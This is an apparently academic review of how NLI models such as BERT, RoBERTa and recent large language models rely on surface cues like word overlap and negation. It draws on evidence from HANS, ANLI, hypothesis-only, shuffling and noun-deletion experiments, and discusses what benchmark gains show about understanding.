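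Calling the nine heads a "heuristic core" is partly an interpretation. The search kept whatever the model needed to reproduce its predictions, so it would also have kept heads that do basic work for any kind of inference every time. With three of the nine heads removed, BERT still labeled 96% of the swapped sentences "entailment". Either other components also detect overlap, or "entailment" is BERT's default when it can't compare the roles. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but they warn that models with seven billion parameters or more might learn differently.

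A behavioral test also suggests that better models still use overlap. *UNMASK* used a language model to rewrite MNLI pairs, removing a surface cue without changing the correct label. Removing word overlap significantly lowered the probability of entailment for both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. The effect was about equally clear in the two models, although RoBERTa-base scores 22 points higher on HANS. The cues in this test were mild, such as more than half of the words being shared, so it doesn't show what happens at complete overlap. But the result is consistent with RoBERTa-base correcting for shared words better, rather than relying on them less.

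### Large language models

Far fewer results exist for large language models. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) notes that work on these models has moved to broader reasoning benchmarks and that few scores on NLI datasets are reported. Its experiments with five small open models include MNLI but not HANS.

A cue that was usually right in the fine-tuning data can still mislead models with billions of parameters. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between five diagnoses for synthetic patient histories. Some histories included an early suggested diagnosis, which was right in 70% of the training examples that had one. The model got 65.8% of test cases right when the history had no suggestion and 37.0% when it had a misleading one. The suggested diagnosis is similar to word overlap in being easy to extract and usually right, but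 the study did not test word overlap itself.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned baseline models answered "entailment" to 94.7% of HANS pairs. Only half of the pairs are entailments, so the models got at most about 11% of the counterexamples right. Replacing the sentences with diagrams of their meaning raised the share of "entailment" answers to 98.3%, while giving the models both diagrams and sentences pushed their answers strongly towards non-entailment. As with several methods discussed earlier, much of the effect was to change which answer the models gave by default.

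The weakness also appears on sentences outside HANS. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 new pairs with premises such as "The girl who greets the dog laughs". This premise entails "The girl laughs" but not "The dog laughs", although both hypotheses use only words from the premise and the second appears in it as an unbroken sequence. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for NLI scored 65.5% on these pairs, where guessing gets 50%.

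Ignatev and colleagues then had an image generator draw each premise and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the hypothesis from the picture. It scored 85.0%. GPT-4o never saw the words of the premise, so it couldn't match them with the hypothesis. Of its 30 errors, 25 came from faulty pictures, such as one of a laughing dog, and only five from misjudging a correct one. GPT-4o can therefore do the task when word matching is impossible, but this test didn't measure how it would do with the text alone.

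Prompted models, which receive a few examples in their input and no further training, seem less prone to the shortcut. *Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) compared fine-tuned RoBERTa models with prompted LLaMA and Alpaca models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, on ordinary and adversarial test sets, including HANS and ANLI. The prompted models were weaker overall, but misleading cues in their examples affected them much less. The account of easy features predicts this, because prompting doesn't change any parameters and so can't reinforce the overlap cue over hundreds of thousands of MNLI pairs. The prompted model described earlier, with 530 billion parameters, even erred towards "non-entailment" on some constructions.

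Newer models can still default to one answer when they lack evidence. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from MNLI pairs and tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 on them. One model gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the pairs, up from 38% with the nouns intact. The experiment didn't test word overlap, but it means that future HANS results for such a model would need separate figures for entailments and counterexamples, as BERT's did.

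The strongest models of 2026 very probably judge HANS's sentences about lawyers and actors correctly when simply asked, although published HANS scores for them are lacking. Fine-tuning on data like MNLI still seems to produce the word-overlap shortcut, though there is little evidence yet on how much this affects models with billions of parameters. Among models fine-tuned this way, RoBERTa-large nearly avoids the shortcut when the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, but not when it is a fragment of the premise that is false on its own.

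## Other surface cues that adversarially trained models use

Adversarial collection may have missed shortcuts other than word overlap. Researchers have looked for them by removing the premise, shuffling the words or deleting all the nouns, then checking how often the model still gives the right label. If accuracy stays high when a reader could no longer work out the label, the model must be using some other cue in the wording.

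### Removing the premise

A hypothesis-only model is trained and tested without premises, so it can learn only what the hypotheses reveal about the label. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa this way and compared it with models given both the premise and the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI | Both texts | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
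| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI | Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |
| ANLI alone | Both texts | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 86.3 |
| ANLI alone | Hypothesis only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 51.9 |
| SNLI and MNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 62.0 |

With all the training data, the premise adds 24 points on A1 but only 2.6 on A2 and 1.6 on A3, both within sampling error.

Nie and colleagues considered two explanations, either that the test pairs are very hard or that the training data are poor. To rule out poor data, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone. It reached 86.3% on MNLI, about the same as BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI, which together have nearly six times as many pairs. They concluded that the A2 and A3 tests are so hard that even the best models of the time could not beat guessing from the hypothesis alone.

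Another reading is that RoBERTa answers these pairs mostly from the hypothesis and gains little from the premise. The ANLI-only run doesn't rule this out. It shows that ANLI can teach a model to use premises, since the premise adds 34 points on MNLI, but with the same training data the premise adds only 0.7 points on A2 and 1.5 on A3. The two readings could both be true, because a model that can't work out a hard pair can still beat chance by using cues in the hypothesis, much as BERT seems to fall back on overlap when a sentence is passive.

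How Nie and colleagues chose the test pairs also narrows the gap. A2 and A3 contain only pairs that RoBERTa got wrong, which excludes most pairs on which the premise helped it. A1 is fairer in this respect because it was collected against BERT, and the premise clearly matters on A1.

Besides, a hypothesis-only score describes a different model from the one that sees both texts, as Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) point out in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 300 SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and edited each premise so that the right label changed. In one pair they moved a girl and her ox from a green field to the Sahara, which changed the label for the hypothesis that she is riding in a desert from contradiction to entailment. RoBERTa-base, trained on SNLI with both texts,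 predicted the new label 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time for changes from neutral to entailment.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues automated this kind of check in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). They replace the premise with one from a random other pair, which almost always makes "neutral" the right label, and count how often the model changes its earlier prediction of "entailment" or "contradiction". They found that reliance on one part of the input depends mainly on the dataset, so the reassuring SNLI result may not hold elsewhere. Neither team tested models on ANLI. Swapping premises within A2 and A3 would be an easy way to test whether RoBERTa ignores them.

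Even very simple cues help considerably in predicting ANLI labels. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* used a classifier that looks only at single words and adjacent word pairs in the hypothesis. Trained separately on each dataset's hypotheses, it scored 54.3% on MNLI and 42.0% to 43.1% on the three ANLI rounds. On A3, it came within two and a half points of RoBERTa given both premise and hypothesis.

Nobody seems to have established which words matter most. Nie and colleagues suggest that contradictions may contain more negation. Numbers may be another cue. Among the development pairs that Williams and colleagues tagged as having a label that depends on numbers, only 17% in A1, 21% in A2 and 24% in A3 are neutral, so a model could beat chance on many hypotheses containing a date or an age by ruling out "neutral". This is a guess, because the tag doesn't cover every pair that contains a number.

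### Shuffling the words

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning it on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI. They kept only ANLI development pairs that the model labelled correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. They randomly rearranged the words of one sentence in each pair ten times and measured how many labels were still correct, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

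| Change to the sentence | Labels still correct |
|---|---|
| Two nouns swapped | 70.4% |
| Single words shuffled | 54.9% |
| Two-word pieces shuffled | 64.1% |
| Three-word pieces shuffled | 68.8% |

They convert the accuracy p into a sensitivity score, which is 0 if shuffling changes nothing and 1 if it reduces the model to chance:

sensitivity = (100 − p) / (100 − chance)

For single words this gives 45.1 / 66.7 = 0.68. The same kind of model scores 0.52 on RTE, a small older NLI dataset, and 0.18 on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a passage answers a question. So word order matters more on ANLI than on either RTE or QNLI, but RoBERTa-large still gets more than half of the scrambled pairs right.

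The 70.4% of original labels kept after the noun swap isn't evidence of the overlap shortcut, although the swap looks like the closest thing to HANS on ANLI's own sentences because it leaves overlap unchanged. Swapping two nouns usually destroys an entailment, but a neutral or contradictory hypothesis will often stay that way. If the three labels were equally common, a perfect reader who rejected every swapped entailment and kept every other label would still keep 67% of the original labels. Pham and colleagues don't give separate results for each label, which would be needed to distinguish the shortcut from correct reading.

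Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, shuffled the ANLI test sets and scored RoBERTa-large on every pair, including those it had got wrong before the shuffling. Its accuracy fell to 35.5%, 33.8% and 36.0% on the three rounds, close to chance. This conflicts less with the 54.9% from Pham and colleagues than it seems to, because their figure covers only the pairs their model first got right. Those pairs were 57% of the full development set, so 54.9% of them is about 31% of all pairs.

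The shuffled scores are also well below those of the hypothesis-only models and the simple word classifier, which gets about 42%. A model that answered mainly from telltale words in the hypothesis should have kept about that much accuracy, since shuffling removes no words. Either RoBERTa uses something more complex than individual words, or scrambled text lowers its accuracy for unrelated reasons. Elazar and colleagues raise the second problem for tests that remove the premise from the input of a model trained with premises. In those tests, as in tests with shuffled sentences or missing nouns, the model's answers reflect both what it relies on and how it reacts to unfamiliar input.

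Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled the words in both sentences of each pair 100 times. They trained their models only on MNLI, so their results cover ANLI as a test set, not the effect of training on it. The table gives their figures for RoBERTa-large, in percent.

| Measure | MNLI | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact pairs | 90.6 | 45.6 | 27.1 | 26.8 |
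| Pairs with at least one shuffle labelled correctly | 98.7 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| Pairs with more than a third of shuffles labelled correctly | 79.4 | 36.4 | 35.9 | 39.7 |
| Average share of shuffles labelled correctly, for pairs that were right when intact | 70.7 | 39.2 | 46.5 | 48.0 |

The second row means little on its own, because a model that guessed at random 100 times would almost certainly hit the right label at least once, and nobody could pick out the successful shuffle without knowing the answer. The last row is more useful. On MNLI, the model correctly labels most scrambled versions of the pairs it gets right in their original order, while on ANLI it is much closer to chance. Random guessing doesn't explain the MNLI result, because Sinha and colleagues found that the model was usually very confident in those answers. Two NLI experts correctly labelled only 58.1% and 37.8% of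 200 scrambled MNLI pairs, but the comparison favours RoBERTa because the sample contained only shuffles it had labelled correctly.

Pham and colleagues tested a RoBERTa-large model that had trained on ANLI, but they shuffled only one sentence in each pair, while Sinha and colleagues shuffled both. Among pairs it got right when intact, the model kept 60.3% of its labels on A1, 51.4% on A2 and 52.9% on A3. These figures are all higher than those in the last row above, so there is no sign that training on ANLI made word order matter more. However, the difference in shuffling may account for the entire gap.

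Another experiment by Sinha and colleagues makes me doubt that shuffling reveals much about how a model handles ordinary sentences. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI while also training it to give uncertain predictions on scrambled pairs. The share of MNLI pairs that the model still labelled correctly under at least one shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, yet accuracy on intact pairs barely changed (90.5% before, 90.8% after).

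### Deleting nouns

Talman and colleagues also deleted whole classes of words. When they removed the nouns from ANLI's test sets, RoBERTa-large scored 43.7%, 36.0% and 32.4% on rounds A1, A2 and A3. Removing verbs lowered the scores less (to 54.6%, 44.7% and 39.3%), and removing words such as *the* or *and* made almost no difference on A2 and A3. On MNLI, BERT-base fell only from 83.7% to 69.8% without nouns. Talman and colleagues took this contrast as evidence that ANLI is the better test of inference.

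However, a model that answers correctly with the nouns removed isn't always using a shortcut. For example, BERT correctly labeled an MNLI pair as a contradiction when the premise was "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis was "Every single is a". That is a sensible guess from *not all* and *every single*, whatever the nouns were.

ANLI also looks less demanding when the training data is corrupted. Talman and colleagues trained a model on pairs with all the nouns removed and tested it on intact ANLI pairs. It scored 57.6% on A1, 40.3% on A2 and 41.0% on A3. The A3 score is only 3.4 points below that of a model trained normally.

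*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* repeated the deletion tests in 2026 with fine-tuned models and eight large language models. Because the systems start from very different accuracies, it reports the share of above-chance performance that each one retains:

R = 100 × (damaged accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, scores 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 72.8% when the nouns are removed. Chance is 33.3%, so these scores are 54.5 and 39.5 points above chance. R, the percentage of above-chance accuracy that remains without nouns, is therefore 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 = 72.

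Models tend to fall back on a default answer when nouns are missing. Where possible, the study corrects for this by subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest. With this correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retains 49% on MNLI; without it, the model would retain only 22%.

The table gives R after all nouns are removed. The ANLI column is an average over the three rounds, and the last two columns are for newly written pairs.

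| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New pairs in MNLI's style | New pairs without its cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (base for MNLI, large for ANLI) | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
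| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

The RoBERTa-large here is the model Nie and colleagues released after training on all four datasets. Its R is imprecise because its accuracy on intact A3 pairs is only about 11 points above chance, so one point of accuracy changes R by 9. Low starting accuracy can't explain the whole contrast, because Qwen3.8-27B gets 75.2% of intact ANLI pairs right and still retains less than half as much on ANLI as on MNLI.

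Grok 4.7 is the exception, with nearly equal values on the two datasets. It is the only model in the study that reasons before answering, which may let it infer the missing nouns. But this result comes from one model on 400 pairs per task, and its scores don't include the correction for a default answer.

### Memorisation or cues

The study found no sign that large language models do well on damaged MNLI pairs because they saw MNLI during pretraining and recognise what is left. OLMo's developers publish its pretraining data, so the researchers searched it for 13-word sequences from each benchmark. They found text from 72% of A1's premises and 71% of A2's, compared with 21% of MNLI's, so the models were less robust on the more familiar text. Within each dataset, accuracy fell about as much on pairs with a familiar premise as on the rest. Of 80 such comparisons across four models, only seven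 showed a reliable difference, and those went in both directions.

The new pairs are a stronger test because no model could have seen them. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses, either following MNLI's instructions and examples or avoiding its best-known cues, and 14 volunteers checked the labels. This left 368 pairs: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 without those cues, and 52 made up of sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles.

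With nouns removed, all eight language models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. When the researchers kept only the nouns and verbs, the seven models they tested retained less of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%) than on the cue-free pairs (62% to 74%). This is consistent with small words such as *not* carrying MNLI's cues. In the new set, 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contain a negation, and none of the cue-free ones do.

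The two kinds of pair differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, and most pairs have a label from only one volunteer. But if one kind were harder in general, the difference would not reverse when different words are missing, so cues are the better explanation.

### The ANLI test set and models trained on ANLI

The deletion results support using ANLI as a test set, since fewer of its pairs can still be answered once the nouns are deleted. They don't show that training on ANLI makes a model rely less on cues, because language models not fine-tuned on ANLI show the same contrast as RoBERTa-large, which was. To isolate the effect of training, a study would have to give the same MNLI pairs, with words deleted, to models trained with and without ANLI, and none of these studies did so.

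ANLI's advantage also depends on which part of the input is removed. When *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* removed the premise, six language models retained 17% to 39% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and 15% to 37% on ANLI. Some of this performance may come from prior knowledge rather than surface cues, because many ANLI premises are Wikipedia passages about named people and places, and a model that has already learned the facts can classify the hypothesis without the passage. Prior knowledge probably also explains why five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence on biomedical questions that had no detectable cues in their wording.

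In Nie and colleagues' hypothesis-only experiments, a model trained on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses scores at or below chance on ANLI's test sets. The target models had trained on the same cues, so pairs on which those cues worked would rarely have fooled them. But a model trained only on ANLI hypotheses gets 51.9% on MNLI. Its margin above chance is about two thirds that of the model trained on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses. ANLI's training set therefore still contains much of the hypothesis-only signal that its test sets exclude, probably because most of its pairs are failed attempts to fool the model.

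One of Nie and colleagues' stress tests measures the effect of negation on models that see both texts. It works like the word-overlap stress test, but the added phrase is "and false is not true". RoBERTa scored 61.9% without ANLI in its training data and 62.2% with it, about 29 points below its accuracy on ordinary pairs. Most of that drop comes from adding an odd phrase at all, since "and true is true" lowers accuracy by about 23 points. The rest is roughly the effect of *not*, which is nearly the same with ANLI (5.2 points) as without it (6.0). The model trained with ANLI therefore probably still uses negation as a cue as well as overlap, although negation has a much smaller effect than complete overlap does on HANS.

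## What a higher benchmark score shows about understanding

When a model's accuracy on ANLI rises after retraining, it is tempting to conclude that the model understands language better. The argument has five steps:

1. The retrained model labels more ANLI test pairs correctly than before.
2. Every test pair fooled a strong model, so the shortcuts that model used rarely give the right label.
3. So the retrained model must be working out what the sentences mean.
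4. A model that can do this for ANLI's sentences can do it for others too.
5. So the retrained model understands more.

The overlap evidence mainly weakens step 3. If RoBERTa-large had improved on ANLI by working out meanings, it should also have improved on the short, simple sentences in HANS. But training on ANLI greatly raised its accuracy on ANLI while barely raising it on HANS. A defender of the argument could keep step 3 and give up step 4 by arguing that the model learned to interpret Wikipedia paragraphs but not sentences about lawyers and actors. This would make the conclusion much weaker, because most people don't use "understanding" to mean an ability tied to one kind of text.

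### Three causes of a gain

ANLI accuracy can rise because a model has become better at inference in general, because it has stopped making the particular errors that past target models made, or because it has learned new surface cues from the new training data. These can happen together, but each would lead to different results on other tests. In the table, a fresh test is a set of pairs on new topics, written by other people after training and without a target model.

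| Cause | ANLI | HANS | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better inference in general | Rises, including on rounds left out of training | Counterexample accuracy rises and entailment accuracy holds, except where the model lacks the grammar | Rises |
| Repair of past targets' errors | Rises most on the kinds of pair that writers attacked | Changes little unless writers attacked overlap | Rises only where the same kinds of error come up |
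| New cues in the new data | Rises even for a model that never sees the premise | Stays flat, or one class gains while the other loses | Rises only if the new pairs contain the same cues |

RoBERTa's results suggest that the new training data both repaired weaknesses and taught the model new cues. Its numerical reasoning, which writers attacked heavily, improved on an outside test. The hypothesis-only experiments by Nie and colleagues roughly indicate how much new cues could contribute. When they added FEVER-NLI and ANLI to the training data, the gain in accuracy without the premise was 48% to 72% of the gain with it, depending on the round. A model could therefore have made about half of the gain or more without reading premises. The cues' true contribution may be much smaller, since a model that sees both texts need not rely on them.

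Fixing one kind of error is still useful. A model that makes fewer mistakes about dates is better at that part of the task, even if it hasn't improved at the rest.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result on the odds between two explanations:

odds after = odds before × P(result | general improvement) / P(result | repair)

In this example, general improvement and repair start out equally likely, and new cues are ignored. All the probabilities below are invented, and those in the two HANS rows are conditional on the ANLI gain.

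| Result | Probability under general improvement | Probability under repair | Ratio | Belief in general improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI accuracy rises by ten points | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| HANS counterexample accuracy then rises too, with entailments steady | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 87% |
| HANS counterexample accuracy does not rise | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 33% |

The ANLI gain raises the probability that the model's understanding has improved by only three percentage points, because repairing specific errors would also be likely to raise the score. A bigger gain would be stronger evidence only if such repairs were unlikely to produce one that big. The matching gain on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut, is much stronger evidence because those repairs would rarely cause it.

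A flat HANS score doesn't rule out general improvement, since a model might infer better and still not know how the passive works. The example therefore gives a HANS gain a probability of only 0.6 under general improvement. If researchers report only overall accuracy on HANS, a model could also gain by answering "non-entailment" more often, so a rise might have a probability of 0.3 under repair. The ratio would then be 2, and belief in general improvement would reach only 69%.

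### Adversarial tests as measures of ability

Bowman and Dahl argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that adversarial test sets obscure the abilities researchers want to measure. They expect a clear improvement on a fully valid benchmark to carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task on the same kind of text. Building a test set from the pairs that one model gets wrong doesn't guarantee that improvements will carry over, and it rewards models that are "different without being better".

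If two models each mislabel 10% of all pairs and their errors are independent, the models are equally accurate overall. But on a test made only of the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores about 90%.

Bowman and Dahl also point out that this selection removes examples that test skills the target model has already mastered. A new model could lose those skills without losing any points. RoBERTa kept its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI, so this didn't obviously happen with ANLI.

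In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of target model matters. They used AFLite, an algorithm that makes an existing test adversarial by filtering it. AFLite takes the vector that a partly fine-tuned model computes for each pair, trains many simple classifiers on these vectors, removes the pairs that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. Phang and colleagues filtered four standard tests, including MNLI and SNLI, with each of 18 models in turn.

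Filtering with a stronger model left a harder test. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI development set, but none scored above 45% on the pairs that remained after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking changed with the filter, and nearly every model fell several places when its own pretrained version was used as the filter. Some changes in ranking are inevitable when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, since a few pairs can decide the order. The remaining pairs also had lower agreement among the original annotators, so the comparison depended heavily on contested labels.

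The effect on ANLI looks milder. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on SNLI and MNLI and found that most scored at chance on rounds two and three (A2 and A3). RoBERTa-large, the target in those rounds, scored markedly below chance, while the largest DeBERTa models scored above it. The pairs are therefore hard for all the models and hardest for the target. A small lead over RoBERTa-large on A2 or A3 is weak evidence of better understanding, but a large lead is hard to explain only by a model making different errors from RoBERTa-large.

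Kiela and colleagues value adversarial tests for exposing failures. They argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for a system that people rely on in critical settings. The number of verified errors that writers find is a lower bound on the number that exist. Their measure, the validated model error rate, is the number of errors confirmed by people divided by the number of examples written.

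"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" reports a validated model error rate of 33.24% for NLI, over 170,294 examples. That can't be the rate for all of them, because about 169,000 come from ANLI's three rounds, where the rate was 9.5%. The 33.24% figure probably describes only the fourth round, which had just begun.

The errors that writers find are a lower bound on the errors a model makes. Finding them is good evidence that the model is flawed, but finding fewer is weak evidence that it has improved, because the writers may have run out of ideas. Kiela and colleagues advise testing on every past round and on good fixed test sets, not just the newest round.

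Bowman and Dahl's criticism extends to test sets like HANS. They think expert-written examples help diagnose specific failures but skew a general benchmark towards whatever experts already study. They would prefer better versions of ordinary tests. But ordinary tests such as MNLI contain too few counterexamples with complete word overlap to reveal the shortcut. They also suggest having experts add examples wherever a crowdsourced test has gaps, which would fill this one.

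### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

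They recommend that when a benchmark requires world knowledge but isn't meant to measure it, researchers test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. This applies to ANLI because most of its development pairs depend on outside facts or plausibility, so a model could gain points by learning more facts without getting better at inference.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same result every time and still leave out part of what it should cover. A benchmark can also be useful for measuring a specific change but unsuitable as a general label. This seems true of ANLI, because its scores register gains in numerical reasoning but barely reflect a model's reliance on the word-overlap shortcut.

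Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what makes a test valid:

- On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, the ability must really exist in the test-taker, and differences in that ability must cause the differences in scores.
- On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, the evidence must support the conclusions that people draw from the scores.
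- On the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, an ability gets its meaning from its expected relations to other abilities and tasks. Researchers check whether the scores show those relations.

The causal account supports the view that a model's behaviour on a test can never show whether it understands. A table that stored the right label for every ANLI pair would score 100% without any inference. On this view, researchers also need evidence about how a model produces its answers, such as the results of the experiments that removed attention heads from BERT. Freiesleben thinks that such work has so far explained only narrow behaviours, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute.

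Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because it avoids this question. On that account, if ANLI measured a general ability to draw inferences, large gains on ANLI should usually come with gains on other inference tests. They mostly don't come with gains on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut. This counts against calling the ANLI gain "understanding", whatever is happening inside the model.

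A lookup table of stored answers could pass a fixed test without any understanding, which is a strong objection to relying on one such test. But the table would fail on the first new sentence pair, so the objection weakens as tests become more varied. The remaining dispute is about the meaning of "understanding", which no NLI score could resolve.

### Human shortcuts and degrees of understanding

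People also take shortcuts when they read. They skim, and they often accept a plausible sentence without working through its grammar. If they can do this and still understand language, a model's reliance on shared words can't prove that it understands nothing. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* likewise treats understanding as "a matter of degree", and concludes that no benchmark score can prove it or rule it out.

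One HANS failure need not be decisive, since a model that handles swapped nouns but not passives has learned something about sentence structure. Comparing such models with people is of limited use, though, because people's errors on HANS don't lean towards "entailment" as RoBERTa-large's do.

Treating understanding as a matter of degree also makes "understands more" harder to define. RoBERTa-large does better on HANS after training on WANLI, and better on ANLI after training on ANLI. Which version understands more overall depends on how much weight one gives each kind of inference. Naming the skill that improved is safer. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) similarly treats its scores as observed performance rather than underlying competence.

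### Current models on ANLI and HANS

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral base models, which had been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. They ranged from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, they did poorly on most NLI tests. One example helped a great deal, and the benefit levelled off at around ten. None of the models exceeded 70% on the development set of ANLI's third round, but 70% is still far above the 44.4% that RoBERTa reached on that round's test set after training on all of ANLI.

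Madaan and colleagues trained two models to check whether test material had appeared in the training data. They searched the training text for sequences of eight word pieces from each benchmark and found almost no sign that such overlaps raised the scores.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* has newer results from November 2026. The table gives accuracy in percent. The new pairs avoid MNLI's best-known cues, and most models' scores on them include a correction for a default answer.

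| Model | MNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8 | 77.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 94.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 93.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 96.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 98.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 94.6 |
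| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (base for MNLI, large for ANLI) | 87.8 | 56.1 | – |

The models rank very differently from column to column. Grok 4.7 is first on ANLI but next to last on MNLI, where a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base beats it by 16 points. Fine-tuning probably taught RoBERTa-base how MNLI's annotators tended to label doubtful pairs, which a prompted model has to guess. That is a more plausible reason for the gap than a better understanding of English. Grok 4.7 gets 98.2% on new pairs written in MNLI's style, for which the researchers kept only labels that the volunteers agreed on.

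Madaan and colleagues also found that doubtful labels account for many apparent errors. They examined 40 MNLI pairs that the largest Llama model got wrong, and all were open to interpretation to some degree. On a subset of MNLI with 100 human judgements per pair, they replaced the original labels with the majority label. This changed 32% of the labels and raised the model's accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7%. Among models this accurate, a higher MNLI score may reflect better guesses about which labels annotators chose rather than better inference.

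Results on HANS are scarcer. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, GPT-4o scored 82% without examples, only about four points above RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MNLI. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether shared words caused GPT-4o's errors, and an earlier prompted model often made errors opposite to those the shortcut would cause. The same study reports 91% for GPT-4o on MNLI, almost ten points more than in the table above. That difference, which is larger than many gains that researchers report as progress, must come from the prompt, the scoring or the version of the model.

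### Fine-tuned models and large language models

A high ANLI score from a prompted language model is better evidence of general inference than the same score from a model fine-tuned on ANLI. The prompted model hasn't been fine-tuned on 163,000 pairs from the same writers, so its score is less likely to come from new cues in ANLI's training set. That explanation can't be ruled out when developers don't publish a model's training data, which could include ANLI or similar pairs.

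ANLI's writers were trying to fool BERT and RoBERTa, so the test excludes many cues that worked for those two models, but it may still contain cues that a much larger model could use.

A high score still doesn't show how a model got its answers. *Caliper* (2026) tested nine leading models on CRASS, a test of causal reasoning, and they scored 90% to 96%. Replacing nouns that tied the questions to familiar things lowered their accuracy by an average of 29.6 points on CRASS and 18.0 points on e-CARE, a second causal test. Some of this loss may be legitimate, since people also use their knowledge of familiar things to reason. But the original scores overstated how well the models could reason from the causal structure alone.

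Word overlap may help large models in a similar way. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B judged 95.4% of metaphorical inference pairs correctly, compared with 88.6% of literal ones. The premise and hypothesis were also more alike in the metaphorical pairs, differing by an average of 6 character edits, compared with 24 in the literal pairs. This is only a correlation, and nearly identical sentences may simply be easier to compare.

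### Checks for a reported gain

A gain on an adversarial benchmark is much stronger evidence of better inference if it passes these checks:

1. **It is larger than the variation between training runs.** The best method in *UNMASK* raised BERT-base's accuracy on lexical-overlap counterexamples from 9.5% to 54.3%, but with a spread of 18.9 points over three runs. A ten-point gain would have been impossible to interpret. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

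2. **The test is large enough.** Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand pairs can reveal an improvement from 80% to 81%. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the errors, but takes about a hundred times as many pairs to detect.

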